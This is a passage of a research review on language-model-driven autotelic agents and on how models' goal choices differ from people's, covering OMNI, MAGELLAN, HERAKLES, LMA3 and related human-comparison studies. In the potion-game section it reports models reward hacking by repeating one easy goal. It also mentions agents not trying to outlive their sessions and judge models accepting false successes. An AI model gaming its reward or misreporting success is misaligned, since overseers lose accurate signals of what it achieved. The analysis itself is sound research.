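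Zhang and colleagues also expect the model to become a worse guide if someone trains a task generator to produce tasks that the model rates highly. They suggest correcting the model with further human judgements as needed.

### Goals written as code

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues dropped the fixed list. A simulated robot worked in a realistic kitchen, and GPT-4 read which tasks it could and could not do and proposed new ones. GPT-4 also wrote code to check whether the robot had succeeded. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes the general method. A language model receives a goal $g$ and some information about the environment and writes a program, and the program's output for a state $s$ is the reward:

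$$\text{code}^g \sim \text{LLM}(g, \text{info}), \qquad r^g(s) = \text{code}^g(s)$$

Once the model has written the program, the agent can train without calling the model again, whereas LMA3 has to call its language model after every episode.

When the robot could find an apple, a knife and a potato but could not pick up the apple, GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato with the knife, picking up the knife, and finding the coffee machine. Over a million steps, agents given GPT-4's tasks learned 13 tasks to a success rate above 60%. Agents that chose randomly generated tasks by learning progress learned two, and agents that practised random tasks without ranking them learned none. A random task could involve up to ten conditions in a row and was usually too hard, so GPT-4 may have helped by proposing easier tasks, and the comparison does not show that choosing interesting tasks mattered.

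The code may also not match the sentence. For "Slice the potato with the knife", GPT-4's code checks that the potato comes into view, then the knife, and then that the potato is sliced, but not that the robot used the knife. In an example from the random tasks, where GPT-4 translated code into English, the code checks for a knife in the pot, but the English describes a spatula in the pot and a knife in the microwave. An agent trained on this pair would learn the wrong meaning for the sentence.

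The kitchen's programming interface also limits the goals. Code can test whether an object is visible, open, sliced or in the robot's grip, and GPT-4 can combine these properties without limit, but a goal such as "make the kitchen cosy" would have to be expressed as some combination of them. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) loosens this limit by having the language model write code for the environment as well as the task. Another check compares each new task with the most similar ones in an archive and judges whether it is novel, surprising or otherwise worthwhile. This check comes afterwards because the archive is too long for the model to read while inventing tasks, and because judging an idea is often easier than coming up with one.

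*Autotelic LLM-Based Exploration for Goal-Conditioned RL* focuses more on what the agent can learn. Its language model writes each goal directly as reward code, using estimates of difficulty and learnability, and the agent chooses among the goals based on learning progress. In preliminary experiments, this method produced a higher proportion of learnable goals than a version of OMNI-EPIC adapted to the same kind of agent. According to *HERAKLES*, the reward functions consist of named sequences of subgoals. This makes the test for success exact, but only someone who can read code can tell precisely what the agent is trying to do.

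Programming puzzles go further in this direction, since the task itself is code. Teodorescu (2023), in *Codeplay*, trained one language model to set puzzles for another to solve, and found that adjusting the setter's reward could trade difficulty against novelty. The balance between them thus depended on a number that the researcher chose. *ACES* (2023) generates varied puzzles by targeting combinations of ten skills, with a language model labelling the skills each puzzle needs. It would miss any variety that those skills don't capture.

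### Predicting its own progress

OMNI can test its agent on every task because it has only about a thousand of them. *MAGELLAN* handles much larger sets by having the agent predict its own learning progress. Ideally, an agent would choose a goal $g$ by how much its chance of success, $P(g)$, will rise over the next $k$ episodes of practice:

$$LP(g) = P_{t+k}(g) - P_t(g)$$

Nobody can measure in advance how much an agent will improve on a goal, so most systems assume that it will keep improving on goals where it has recently improved. These systems need to compare how well the agent does on each goal now with how well it did before. An agent that records results only for the goals it practises will not notice that learning to grow a fern has also made it better at growing a rose. Researchers can group ferns and roses by hand, but they have to know beforehand which goals belong together.

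In MAGELLAN, the agent is a small language model that reads its goal and surroundings as text and chooses actions. A second copy of the model reads a goal and predicts the probability, $C(g)$, that the agent will achieve it. This copy trains on the agent's recent successes and failures. The system keeps older versions of the predictor and compares the latest one, at time $t$, with the one from $N$ updates earlier:

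$$\widehat{ALP}(g) = \left| C_t(g) - C_{t-N}(g) \right|$$

If the current predictor gives "grow the fern" a 40% chance of success and the older version gave it 10%, the estimated progress is 0.3. The agent mostly picks goals in proportion to their estimated progress, but it chooses at random at least a fifth of the time. Because the predictor learns which goals resemble each other, a success with the fern can also raise its estimate for the rose.

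The experiments took place in LittleZoo, where a goal is an instruction together with a starting set of objects. Of 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible. A lion cannot grow in a scene without water, for example, because its food chain begins with a plant, which needs water. Only 0.1% of the goals, about 25, involved growing carnivores, so an agent that practised all the goals equally for 500,000 episodes would attempt each one about 20 times and spend about 500 episodes on carnivores.

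Over eight runs, MAGELLAN was the only method without hand-made goal groups that reached a success rate of 90% in every category. An agent with hand-made groups learned faster because the researchers had put all the impossible goals into one group that it could easily avoid. MAGELLAN had to learn which goals were impossible, and it misjudged a few carnivore goals as impossible.

MAGELLAN also predicted the agent's success reasonably well on goals it had never practised. Its estimates differed from the actual success rate by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for hand-made groups of goals and 0.53 for an agent that knew only about goals it had tried. When researchers replaced all the goals while the agent was still learning to grow carnivores, the agent using MAGELLAN kept practising this under the new goals and did as well as with the hand-made groups. When they replaced the goals after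 the agent had stopped improving at anything, it found new goals to learn faster with the hand-made groups.

MAGELLAN draws on human language through a pre-trained language model, which represents similar sentences in similar ways. This was not enough by itself. Before training, the model's internal representations of the goals showed no visible grouping, and a predictor whose language model stayed frozen did poorly. The useful groups emerged as the agent learned from its own results, including separate clusters for goals that were impossible for different reasons. These groups reflect what the agent can do rather than what people want.

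An agent that chooses its goals by learning progress tends to neglect a difficult but important goal while its success rate on that goal stays at zero. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to handle many objects but has never peeled an egg. A language model given this history might judge that the agent only needs more attempts.

Teodorescu and colleagues tried another rule in their ScienceWorld study. The agent chose sequences of goals that it achieved some of the time, and then explored at random from wherever it ended up. This made it significantly more competent overall. A goal of medium difficulty can thus be a useful stepping stone, even when the agent has little left to learn about the goal itself.

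MAGELLAN used a model with only 248 million parameters in a controlled text world, and it advises against generalising its findings to real-world learning.

### Turning mastered goals into steps

Even when an agent chooses its goals well, some of them take many steps to reach. If making a pickaxe requires a table, which requires wood, an agent that acts one small step at a time will seldom complete the whole sequence by chance. HERAKLES addresses this by letting the agent use goals it has mastered as single steps toward harder ones.

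The system has two parts. Mistral 7B, a language model, reads the goal and a description of the scene and selects a subgoal. A much smaller network, with about two million parameters, uses the image to try to carry out the subgoal. If the attempt reaches the original goal, the small network trains on the complete sequence of movements so that it can eventually reach that goal by itself. The language model can then use that goal as a single step in a longer plan.

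A predictor like MAGELLAN's estimates the small network's chance of achieving each subgoal from the current state. HERAKLES uses this estimate as the probability of offering the subgoal to the language model, subject to a minimum. Without the minimum, the agent might never practise a subgoal with a low estimate, and the estimate would never rise.

The designers trained HERAKLES for 250,000 steps on 17 goals in Crafter and compared it with three other systems, all of which chose their goals by MAGELLAN's method. The others improved faster at first but stalled after the easy goals, while HERAKLES kept improving and learned to make a stone pickaxe. BOSS also plans with a language model but starts from a library of pre-trained skills. The hardest skill it reached was placing a table.

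The designers then tested the agents on goals they had not trained on. HERAKLES had a success rate of 0.92 on "collect wood" and 0.91 on "collect 4 woods". The rate for POAD, a language model that chooses every small action itself, fell from 0.80 to 0.07. POAD was better at making a wooden pickaxe (0.75 against 0.47), but it never made a wooden sword, which needs the same preparation. HERAKLES made the sword 40% of the time, though this result varied a great deal between its five runs.

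These numbers raise a problem for OMNI's idea of a boring task. To a person, "collect 4 woods" is a dull variation on "collect wood", and HERAKLES does it nearly as easily, but POAD still has to learn it. OMNI's language model is given the tasks the agent already does well, but because it judges interest from human writing, it could still lead POAD to skip practice it needs.

HERAKLES doesn't invent its goals. It assumes that some other mechanism has already supplied a list of goals and their reward functions, and its language model can only pick goal descriptions from that list. The paper suggests connecting HERAKLES to a system that generates goals, which would bring back the difficulties of writing reliable tests for success.

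### Agents without a list or an outside judge

Some recent agents have neither a fixed list of goals nor a separate program to check their work. Nachkov and colleagues built a file-system agent that writes its own tasks when its designers' program prompts it to. They point out that such an agent's goals always depend on its implementation and instructions, even if it is told only to maximise its "long-term creative impact". Eko, the agent Cloos and colleagues built, is not prompted for tasks, and no reward or checking program responds to what it does. Eko can attempt anything that Claude proposes and that its body can do on the island, but only Claude judges whether an attempt succeeded or was worth making.

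The table compares these systems with IMAGINE and LMA3.

| System | Who proposes goals | Who filters or ranks them | Who judges success | What lies out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMAGINE | A word-swapping rule | Nobody; the choice is random | A learned reward function | New words and new sentence structures |
| LMA3 | A language model | The same model, which picks what seems interesting | The same model | Goals that the model does not think of |
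| ELLM | A language model that reads a caption | A rule against repeats within an episode | A comparison of captions with goals | Anything the captioner cannot describe or the model never suggests |
| OMNI with a fixed list | The experimenters | Learning progress and a language model | The game | Goals not on the list |
| OMNI in the kitchen | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and learning progress | Code that GPT-4 wrote | Properties that the kitchen's interface does not include |
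| *OMNI-EPIC* | A language model | A second check against similar past tasks | Code that a language model wrote | Worlds that the model cannot program, and tasks it finds dull |
| *Autotelic LLM-Based Exploration for Goal-Conditioned RL* | A language model that writes code | Estimates of difficulty and learning progress | The same code | Goals that nobody can express as reward code |
| *MAGELLAN* | The experimenters | The agent's prediction of its own progress | The game | Goals not on the list |
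| *HERAKLES* | The experimenters | MAGELLAN's method, with a language model choosing the subgoals | The game | Goals not on the list |
| Eko | Claude Opus 4.7 | The same model | The same model | Goals that do not occur to the model or that its body cannot carry out |

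## Do language models pick the goals that people would pick?

Most of the systems in the table rely on a language model to judge what is worth doing, on the assumption that it shares human interests. Several research groups have tested this assumption by giving people and models the same choice and comparing their answers.

### Six potions

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* reports the most detailed comparison, which uses a game about brewing potions. In each round, the player picks one of six potions as the goal and then picks ingredients one at a time. The flask either fills or stays empty. Each potion's recipe is a fixed sequence of two or four ingredients, which the player has to find by trial and error. Some recipes share a hidden structure, so finding one can help the player find another.

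After 12 practice rounds with assigned potions, the player has 144 rounds of free choice. The player then takes an unannounced test, brewing each of the six potions four times without feedback. The 175 people in the comparison were university students who had played the game for an earlier experiment. They got no extra pay or credit for learning recipes, so any effort to learn came mostly from their own interest.

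The researchers gave the game to five models as text, with a record of earlier rounds, and ran each model 50 times. Four were general models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B. The fifth, Centaur, had extra training on psychology experiments so that it would imitate human participants.

To measure how widely a player spread its choices, the researchers used entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i \ln p_i$$

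Here $p_i$ is the share of free rounds in which the player chose potion $i$. A player who always chooses the same potion scores 0, and one who chooses all six equally often scores $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$. The table gives averages. Its last row is a later check in which GPT-5.4 played on a web page like the one people used.

| Player | Goal entropy | Chance of repeating the last goal | Success in free rounds | Success in the later test |
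|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.67 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.51 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Centaur | 1.41 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 on the web page | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

People tended to work out the recipes gradually and then rehearse them in turn. In a typical run, GPT-5 chose a single potion in nearly every round and brewed it correctly almost every time. This explains its poor test score. Four of the six potions need two ingredients, and a random guess at one of these succeeds one time in 12, against one in 24 for a four-ingredient potion. A player who knew one two-ingredient recipe and guessed the rest would therefore score

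$$\frac{1 + \frac{3}{12} + \frac{2}{24}}{6} \approx 0.22$$

which is what GPT-5 scored. Qwen played in much the same way. The researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the models exploited a known way to get positive feedback, although nobody had offered them an incentive to do so. It is a sensible way to fill flasks, but an agent that chose goals by learning progress would have moved on once it had mastered the recipe.

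Claude's favourite potion was the first on the list in every run, and Claude kept choosing it despite hardly ever finding the recipe. Centaur switched potions more often than people did and learned little, despite its training.

Gemini was a partial exception. It repeated goals and chose easy potions about as often as people did, and it was the only model to rehearse its recipes in cycles as they did. But its entropy was significantly lower than theirs. Its runs were also more alike, since nearly all ended with every recipe learned, while people's test scores varied widely.

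Averages can hide such differences. Claude chose two-ingredient potions 62% of the time and people 61%, but Claude chose them almost always in some runs and almost never in others, presumably depending on which potion was at the top of the list. The researchers therefore also combined the measures of goal choice and compared each run with the person it most resembled. Every model was further from its closest person than people were from each other.

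### Reasoning, personas and a different interface

GPT-5 had played with its reasoning set to the minimum, so the researchers also prompted three of the models to think through each choice step by step. All three succeeded more often in the free rounds. GPT-5's entropy fell to 0.04, while Qwen's rose to 0.73, still far below people's. Gemini's rose to 1.70, statistically indistinguishable from people's, but it now repeated goals much less than people did.

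Prompting the models to act as the students in the original experiment did not help much either. GPT-5 and Qwen played as before, and Gemini cycled through the potions about five times as often as the students. The researchers then replaced the potions with acrobatic moves in one version and invented words in another. Claude learned far more in the acrobatic version, but the patterns were otherwise the same.

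People had played on a screen while the models read text, which could have affected the comparison. So GPT-5.4, which can operate a computer, also played on the web page, with the same instructions as the students. It differed from people on every measure except which position on the screen it favoured, and it tended to repeat the same potion and ingredients whether or not they worked.

The players chose goals from a menu rather than inventing them, so the results bear more directly on a system like OMNI, which ranks a list, than on LMA3. The game also had only six potions, and newer models may play differently. The researchers describe their result as a lower bound, arguing that if models fail to match people in such a simple setting, nobody should assume a match in a more complex one. The warning seems reasonable, though models could conceivably do better when the goals resemble things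 people write about.

### Ways to pass the time

In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2025) had people and GPT-4o invent their own goals. They asked 176 people to imagine passing the time in a room with a list of ordinary objects. Each person wrote at least three tasks using the objects, each with a goal and a way of keeping score. GPT-4o received the same request, and in a second version it also received one participant's psychological profile, including their personal values and thinking style.

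Relaxation or household activities featured in 32% of people's tasks, compared with 3% of GPT-4o's tasks without a profile and 5% with one. Music, writing and other mental or artistic pursuits made up 74% of GPT-4o's tasks when it had a profile. When the list of objects included another person, 58% of people's tasks involved more than one player, such as a pillow fight or a guessing game. The figure for GPT-4o was 29% without a profile and 24% with one.

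People's values had a small but measurable effect on the tasks they invented. Those who valued openness to change wrote tasks that raters found more novel and more fun. Giving GPT-4o the same information did not make its tasks resemble people's. Lu and colleagues conclude that describing values in a prompt cannot replace a system of values that regulates which goals someone pursues.

Seventy-five raters, who did not know where each task came from, found GPT-4o's tasks more novel and more fun than people's. The comparison may have slightly favoured the model, because the raters saw every valid human task but only the first task GPT-4o wrote for each profile. Lu and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback steers models towards ideas that sound engaging and away from routine ones such as resting or cleaning, but they did not test this.

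The study tested only GPT-4o, and the setting also affects which goals a model picks. LMA3's goal generator produced little besides recipes, so a language model can favour household tasks when its surroundings and prompt suggest them.

### What counts as interesting

A system like OMNI needs a model to judge goals, which is a different skill from inventing them. Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, tested this skill with mathematics problems. In their study, 63 people recruited online each rated ten school-competition problems from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty. Twelve language models rated the same problems 20 times each.

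The models' average ratings agreed well with people's, accounting for between 48% and 78% of the variation in them, depending on the model. When Mishra and colleagues split the people into two halves, one half's ratings accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, so the best models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. This is the strongest evidence for the assumption behind OMNI.

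However, the models seem to have reached their ratings differently. For a typical person, interest and difficulty were only moderately related (an average $R^2$ of 0.47). For the reasoning models, $R^2$ was 0.9 or higher, so their interest ratings closely followed their difficulty ratings. An agent that took advice from such a model might end up with harder goals rather than more interesting ones.

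The models also failed to reproduce the range of human opinion. Mishra and colleagues measured this with the Wasserstein distance, roughly how many points the ratings in one set would have to move, on average, to match those in another. Two halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart. The models were between 12.4 and 21.9 points from people, with the small Mistral 7B closest and OpenAI's o3 furthest. This comparison is a little unfair to the models, since one person asked 20 times would not show the variety of 63 people either. But the lack of variety matters when one model stands in for many people, as when every agent gets its goals from the same source. Pooling the ratings of o3 and three Mistral models reduced the distance to 9.07, about the same as between the two halves of the human group.

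People also differed in their reasons. Mishra and colleagues surveyed 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad about what makes a problem interesting, such as a simple and elegant statement. Their answers covered the whole scale from "not important" to "very important". Most models gave only one or two different answers to each question in 50 attempts.

The last part of the study is the most relevant to agents that set their own goals. Three models wrote 90 competition problems, and 30 new participants rated the valid ones. People found many of these problems interesting, but the models were poor at predicting which. The best model's correlation with human ratings was only 0.34, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. OMNI's kitchen experiment, OMNI-EPIC and LMA3 all use a model to judge goals that a model wrote, so good agreement on human-written problems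 may not carry over to these systems.

### Agents with nothing to do

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave agents neither a task nor a list of options to choose from. He ran six models three times each, with a prompt that included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." An agent could save notes and message a human operator, who replied but did not start conversations. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent's output from one cycle became its input for the next.

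Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven, the agents gave themselves projects. One agent built on o3 designed a search algorithm inspired by ants, in which "negative pheromones" mark paths to avoid, and wrote a program to test it, although it had no way to run the program. In four, the agents experimented on themselves. A Gemini agent predicted its own first action in the next cycle, got it wrong and planned a better experiment. In the other seven, the agents wrote philosophy about their own nature. One went from the Ship of Theseus (whether a ship stays the same once every plank has been replaced) to the operator's mortality.

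The pattern depended heavily on the model. All six runs with GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Only Grok 4 showed all three patterns. Low temperature settings may have made some models' runs more alike, but they can't explain the consistency of GPT-5 and o3, because Mishra and colleagues report that neither model lets users change the temperature.

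The prompt probably influenced the topics. It described the agents as existing in cycles and writing private notes to themselves, and it gave them little else to work with, so their own existence was an obvious thing to write about. The Eko agents, which had cubes and a rock to play with, built towers. Nachkov and colleagues also found that their file-system agent explored its surroundings only if the prompt encouraged it, and even then it often got stuck reading the same files.

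Nobody has put people in the same position as Szeider's agents, so his study can't show how much the agents' choices differ from people's. He attributes the patterns to training data and model design and doesn't claim that the agents are self-aware. No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended.

### Do different models have the same ideas?

Designers could get more varied goals by using several models if the models' ideas differ enough. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the most similar. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, even used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case.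 When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar people's answers would be. Two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they will score fairly high even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8, which Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of sameness. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

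Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models and found that 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. Answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried, so time is a poor example of how models behave in general. Changing the prompt reliably increased variety. They conclude that the published evidence had not established the hivemind effect, but they leave open whether it is real.

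A month later, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) supplied some of the missing human evidence in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They took 390 requests in 13 languages that volunteers had already answered, usually three per request, and collected answers from 23 models with public weights. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for answers from different people. Models' answers were more alike than people's in every language except Basque, where people's were more alike. Answers from the same model were the most alike, at 0.857.

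The comparison between different models needs some caution because the models' answers were about four times as long as people's, and length can affect similarity scores. Davey and colleagues checked for this effect and tried other measures of similarity, but only when comparing repeated answers from the same model.

The evidence that a single model repeats itself is therefore stronger than the evidence that all models give similar answers. In the other experiments too, runs of the same model tended to resemble each other, while GPT-5, Claude and Gemini played the potion game in quite different ways. Two models might give similar answers when asked once for a new goal and still behave very differently when they have to choose, practise and give up goals over many rounds. Using several models could add some variety, but in the mathematics study the pool that best matched human opinion had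 only four models, and adding more tended to make the match worse.

### Whose interests?

A model with a narrow range of interests could still reflect one group of people better than another. These experiments offer little evidence about which group. Their participants were university students, English speakers recruited online, and people interested in mathematics, and a model that matched them would not necessarily match anyone else. Mishra and colleagues ask which people a model should agree with, and note that a student and a research mathematician may need different answers.

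Matching the average person would not be enough either. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* warns that a model which captures only typical responses can leave out minorities and groups with strongly opposed views. This is a problem for the idea of a cultural model, since a culture includes its disagreements. The GPT-4o experiment suggests that a designer can't fix the problem just by describing a person in the prompt.

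Using another language may not make a model's answers much more varied. Davey and colleagues found that a model's answers varied less than people's in all 13 languages, and that the gap tended to be larger in languages the model handled well. They compared answers within each language, so their results do not show whether a model draws on different customs in Japanese than in Spanish. A household robot that uses such a model might well come up with the same few ideas in every home.

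### When a mismatch is welcome

The researchers who ran the potion game point out that matching human choices is not always desirable. They also tested the models on a second game, in which players fill fishing nets with one kind of animal and can abandon a half-full net when a better offer appears. People tend to stick with a net for too long, so an agent that copied them would make the same mistake. Gemini and Qwen stuck with nets about as long as people did, GPT-5 stuck with them even longer, and Centaur gave up too soon. The researchers think differences between models and people are less dangerous than ignoring how large those differences are and where they occur.

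The National Eating Disorders Association in the United States suspended a chatbot called Tessa after it suggested weight-loss goals to people with eating disorders. Losing weight is a very common human goal, so a system that faithfully reproduced what people in general want could have made the same suggestion. The suggestion was a mistake because the goal was harmful to the people receiving it.

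The comparisons also measure what people would choose to do themselves, while an autotelic agent needs something slightly different, namely what people would want an agent to do. Lu and colleagues treat GPT-4o's neglect of rest and pillow fights as a failure to be human-like, which it is. But someone who would spend a free afternoon resting may not want a household robot to do the same, and would probably prefer that it wash the mugs.

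## Does a goal keep its intended meaning when the agent recombines words and judges its own success?

Even if the household robot chooses a goal that its owners would welcome, such as washing the mugs, it could end up doing something else under that name. A goal pairs a sentence with a test for success, and the robot learns from the test. If the test does not match the sentence, people who read the robot's list of goals may approve of every one and still be wrong about what it is practising.

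### A known word on a new kind of object

A verb such as "grow" names a result to aim for, and the listener learns from experience how to achieve it. The listener's understanding of the result or the method can fail to carry over to a new object. IMAGINE's agents had the wrong method for plants, but they could correct it because they understood the result correctly.

The problem is harder to notice when the intended result doesn't carry over to a new object. A robot that learned "clean" from mugs might test for a wet, shiny surface with nothing stuck to it. A desk lamp held under the tap would pass that test, although to a person a clean lamp is dry and free of dust. Any English speaker understands "clean the lamp", but the result they have in mind depends on the object. Practice wouldn't correct the robot, because it would be succeeding by its own test.

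In Playground, where "grow" always means getting bigger, the held-out goals required something simpler, and IMAGINE's reward function did well on most kinds of held-out goal. However, Colas and colleagues tested the function on attempts by a separately trained policy, and warn that the scores may not reflect how well it generalised while training an agent. A policy practises whatever its reward function rewards, even by mistake, so it may drift towards the states where the function is least accurate.

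The function's average F1 score on held-out goals was 0.64. If its precision and recall were equal, both would be 0.64, and about 36% of the states it accepted would not be successes. The F1 score for plants was probably lower.

### A description of something that did not happen

LMA3's relabeller can describe things that did not happen. Even one of the worked examples that Colas and colleagues put in its prompt contains this error. In the example, a player slices a bell pepper, roasts an onion, fries a carrot and then roasts the pepper. One of the sample answers is "cook an onion first then cut a bell pepper", but the player cut the pepper before cooking the onion.

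The reward function should catch errors like this, but it rejects about 9% of successes and accepts about 9% of failures. How many of the accepted goals are false also depends on $p$, the share of claimed goals that the agent really reached:

$$\text{false share of accepted goals} = \frac{0.09\,(1-p)}{0.91\,p + 0.09\,(1-p)}$$

In the sample that people checked, the agent had reached 56% of its claimed goals ($p = 0.56$), so about 7% of the accepted goals were false. If it had reached only one claimed goal in ten, about 47% would be false, even with an equally accurate judge. Failures would then outnumber successes nine to one, so the judge would accept nearly as many failures (9% of them) as successes (91% of them).

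The table repeats the calculation with false-acceptance rates of 4% and 21%, the ends of the 95% interval from that small sample, and keeps the false-rejection rate at 9%.

| Claimed goals that the agent really reached | False share if the judge accepts 4% of failures | If it accepts 9% | If it accepts 21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 3% | 7% | 15% |
| 10% | 28% | 47% | 68% |

These figures hold only if the error rates are the same for every kind of goal, which is doubtful. CookingWorld reports the result of each command in plain words, such as "You slice the orange bell pepper", so the model presumably makes fewer mistakes about slicing than about goals that need interpretation.

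The relabeller's descriptions probably belong near the top row of the table, or above it, because they usually refer to something that happened. An ambitious goal the agent has just composed is more likely to belong in the bottom row. The judge's acceptances are therefore least reliable for new and difficult goals, the ones that make an autotelic agent interesting.

Repetition makes this worse. Suppose the relabeller makes the same false claim about different attempts, and the judge has an independent 9% chance of accepting each claim. The chance that it accepts at least one is $1 - 0.91^{10} \approx 61\%$ after ten attempts and about 85% after 20. One acceptance is enough for LMA3 to store the commands as a skill. Independence is a pessimistic assumption, because a model at temperature 0 will probably give similar verdicts on similar transcripts.

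### A goal with no clear end point

People can see whether a potato is sliced, but those who share a kitchen may disagree about whether it is tidy. To pursue a goal like tidying the kitchen, an agent needs a criterion for when it is done.

The prompt sometimes settles what a goal means. One worked example for LMA3's reward function includes the goal "cook several ingredients", where "several" is taken to mean at least two, though many English speakers would expect three. The choice is small, but the example is in the prompt every time the model judges a goal.

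The wording of a goal can also determine whether it keeps its intended meaning. One of LMA3's goals was "tidy up the kitchen by putting the knife in the cutlery drawer". The second half provides an exact test for the first, but it reduces tidying a kitchen to moving one knife, which is less than people would expect from "tidy up".

In other cases, the subgoals determine what a goal means in practice. LMA3's plan for serving a meal did not include serving it. Its plan for the goal "rearrange the yellow apple and yellow potato inside the kitchen cupboard" was to pick up both and put them in the cupboard. But you can only rearrange things in a cupboard if they are already there, so the plan changed "rearrange" to "put away". Neither loss is serious, but the agent may keep using the phrase as though its meaning had not changed.

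Subgoals give the judge clearer questions, but it has to answer more of them, up to four per goal in LMA3. If each verdict is right 91% of the time and the errors are independent, all four verdicts will be right about 69% of the time ($0.91^4$). The errors are probably not independent, since the same model reaches all four verdicts from the same transcript. Without assuming independence, the figure could be anywhere from 64%, if no two errors ever coincide, to 91%, if the four verdicts are always wrong together.

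Another approach is to write out the full test for success. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, asked people to invent scored single-player games in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys, then translated 98 of the games by hand into short programs. An interpreter runs each program on a record of a player's moves and computes the score, which leaves little doubt about whether the player succeeded.

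Davidson and colleagues assume that translating game descriptions into programs loses something of the originals, and they excluded six games as unclear or under-specified. They also don't see an obvious way to write a program for a goal like "I want to do well in school", and suggest that such a goal may correspond to a range of programs.

Their interpreter leaves out a few rarely used conditions, and in those cases they preferred missing a real success to counting a false one. The same preference would suit LMA3. If the agent had really reached one in ten claimed goals, a stricter judge that accepted 80% of successes and 2% of failures would reduce the false share of accepted goals from 47% to 18%. The stricter judge would reject more real successes, but the agent could often repeat them.

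### Combinations near to and far from human ones

Davidson and colleagues also built a generator that recombines pieces of programs, much as IMAGINE recombined words. It starts from random programs, swaps or regrows parts of them, and keeps those that most resemble human games. It learned to measure resemblance by comparing each human game with 1,024 damaged copies in which a random part of the program had been replaced.

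To keep its output varied, the generator saves the best game it finds for each of 2,000 combinations of features, such as how many ball-throwing or block-stacking elements the game has. The 98 human games cover only 47 of these combinations. A generated game counts as near the human examples if it shares a combination with one of them, and far otherwise.

A hundred people then rated human, near and far games on five-point scales without knowing which was which. The table gives the human games' estimated advantage on the statistical model's underlying scale, not in rating points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

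| Quality | Advantage over near games | Advantage over far games |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 0.00 | 1.04* |
| Fun to play | 0.14 | 1.02* |
| Fun to watch | 0.14 | 0.89* |
| Human-like | 0.20 | 1.40* |
| Creative | 0.23 | 0.49 |

The near games did not differ significantly from human games on these qualities, on difficulty, or on how helpful they were for learning to use the room. The far games were harder to understand, less fun and less human-like. Davidson and colleagues explain that the rules of the far games each make sense, but sometimes do not add up to a coherent game. In one, the player throws golf balls and places blocks, with no apparent connection between the two.

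People recombine too, but with more restraint. In the human games, the five most common of the 126 structures accounted for almost half of all uses, while half of the 126 appeared only once. Nobody proposed stacking balls or throwing the chair, whereas IMAGINE's word-swapping rule does not account for whether an action suits an object.

The ratings have several limitations. The raters did not agree closely with one another, and 30 games of each kind are too few to establish that near games are as good as human ones. The far games may look better than they should, because Davidson and colleagues dropped the ten least human-like of the 40 they sampled. GPT-4 also turned every program into English for the raters, including the human ones, so nobody rated the inventors' own words. Davidson and colleagues published the final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

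Games that scored higher on the generator's measure of resemblance to human examples were more fun and easier to understand, but less creative. An agent that screened its goals with such a measure would probably avoid incoherent ones but favour ordinary ones.

The generator isn't an agent, since it never plays its games or learns from them. The study therefore gives evidence about whether people can understand machine-made goals, and a little about whether they would want them, but none about whether an agent would judge its own success correctly. Its results apply better to LMA3's multi-part goals than to IMAGINE's sentences, which usually have one verb and one object.

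A follow-up, *Goal inference using reward-producing programs in a novel physics environment* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025), begins with a child describing an invented game. A listener can immediately play it, judge how they are doing and suggest variations. This is a good standard for machine-made goals too, but a demanding one, because the listener has to work out from the words what counts as success.

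### A phrase reused many times

In LMA3, the agent can use one combined goal as a step in a later one. If it learned "serve a meal" without serving any food, that goal could still become a step in "host a dinner". A judge that checked only the steps might then approve a dinner at which nobody gets any food.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) studied how text changes as language models repeatedly pass it on. They took 20 texts written by people and asked a model to rephrase each one without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it for a new text, or to continue it. They gave the result to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, and repeated this for 50 steps. They ran every chain five times with each of six models, and tracked how toxic, positive, long and hard to read the texts were.

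Toxicity quickly fell to almost zero, but other changes depended on the model. For example, GPT-3.5 tended to shorten the texts and GPT-4o mini to lengthen them. The result of a single step often predicted the final outcome poorly. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's versions were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step, but by the ninth step Llama's were much less toxic.

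To measure how strongly a chain pulls texts towards a common end state, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a property at the end of the chain, $x_{50}$, from its value in the original text, $x_0$:

$$x_{50} = I + s\,x_0$$

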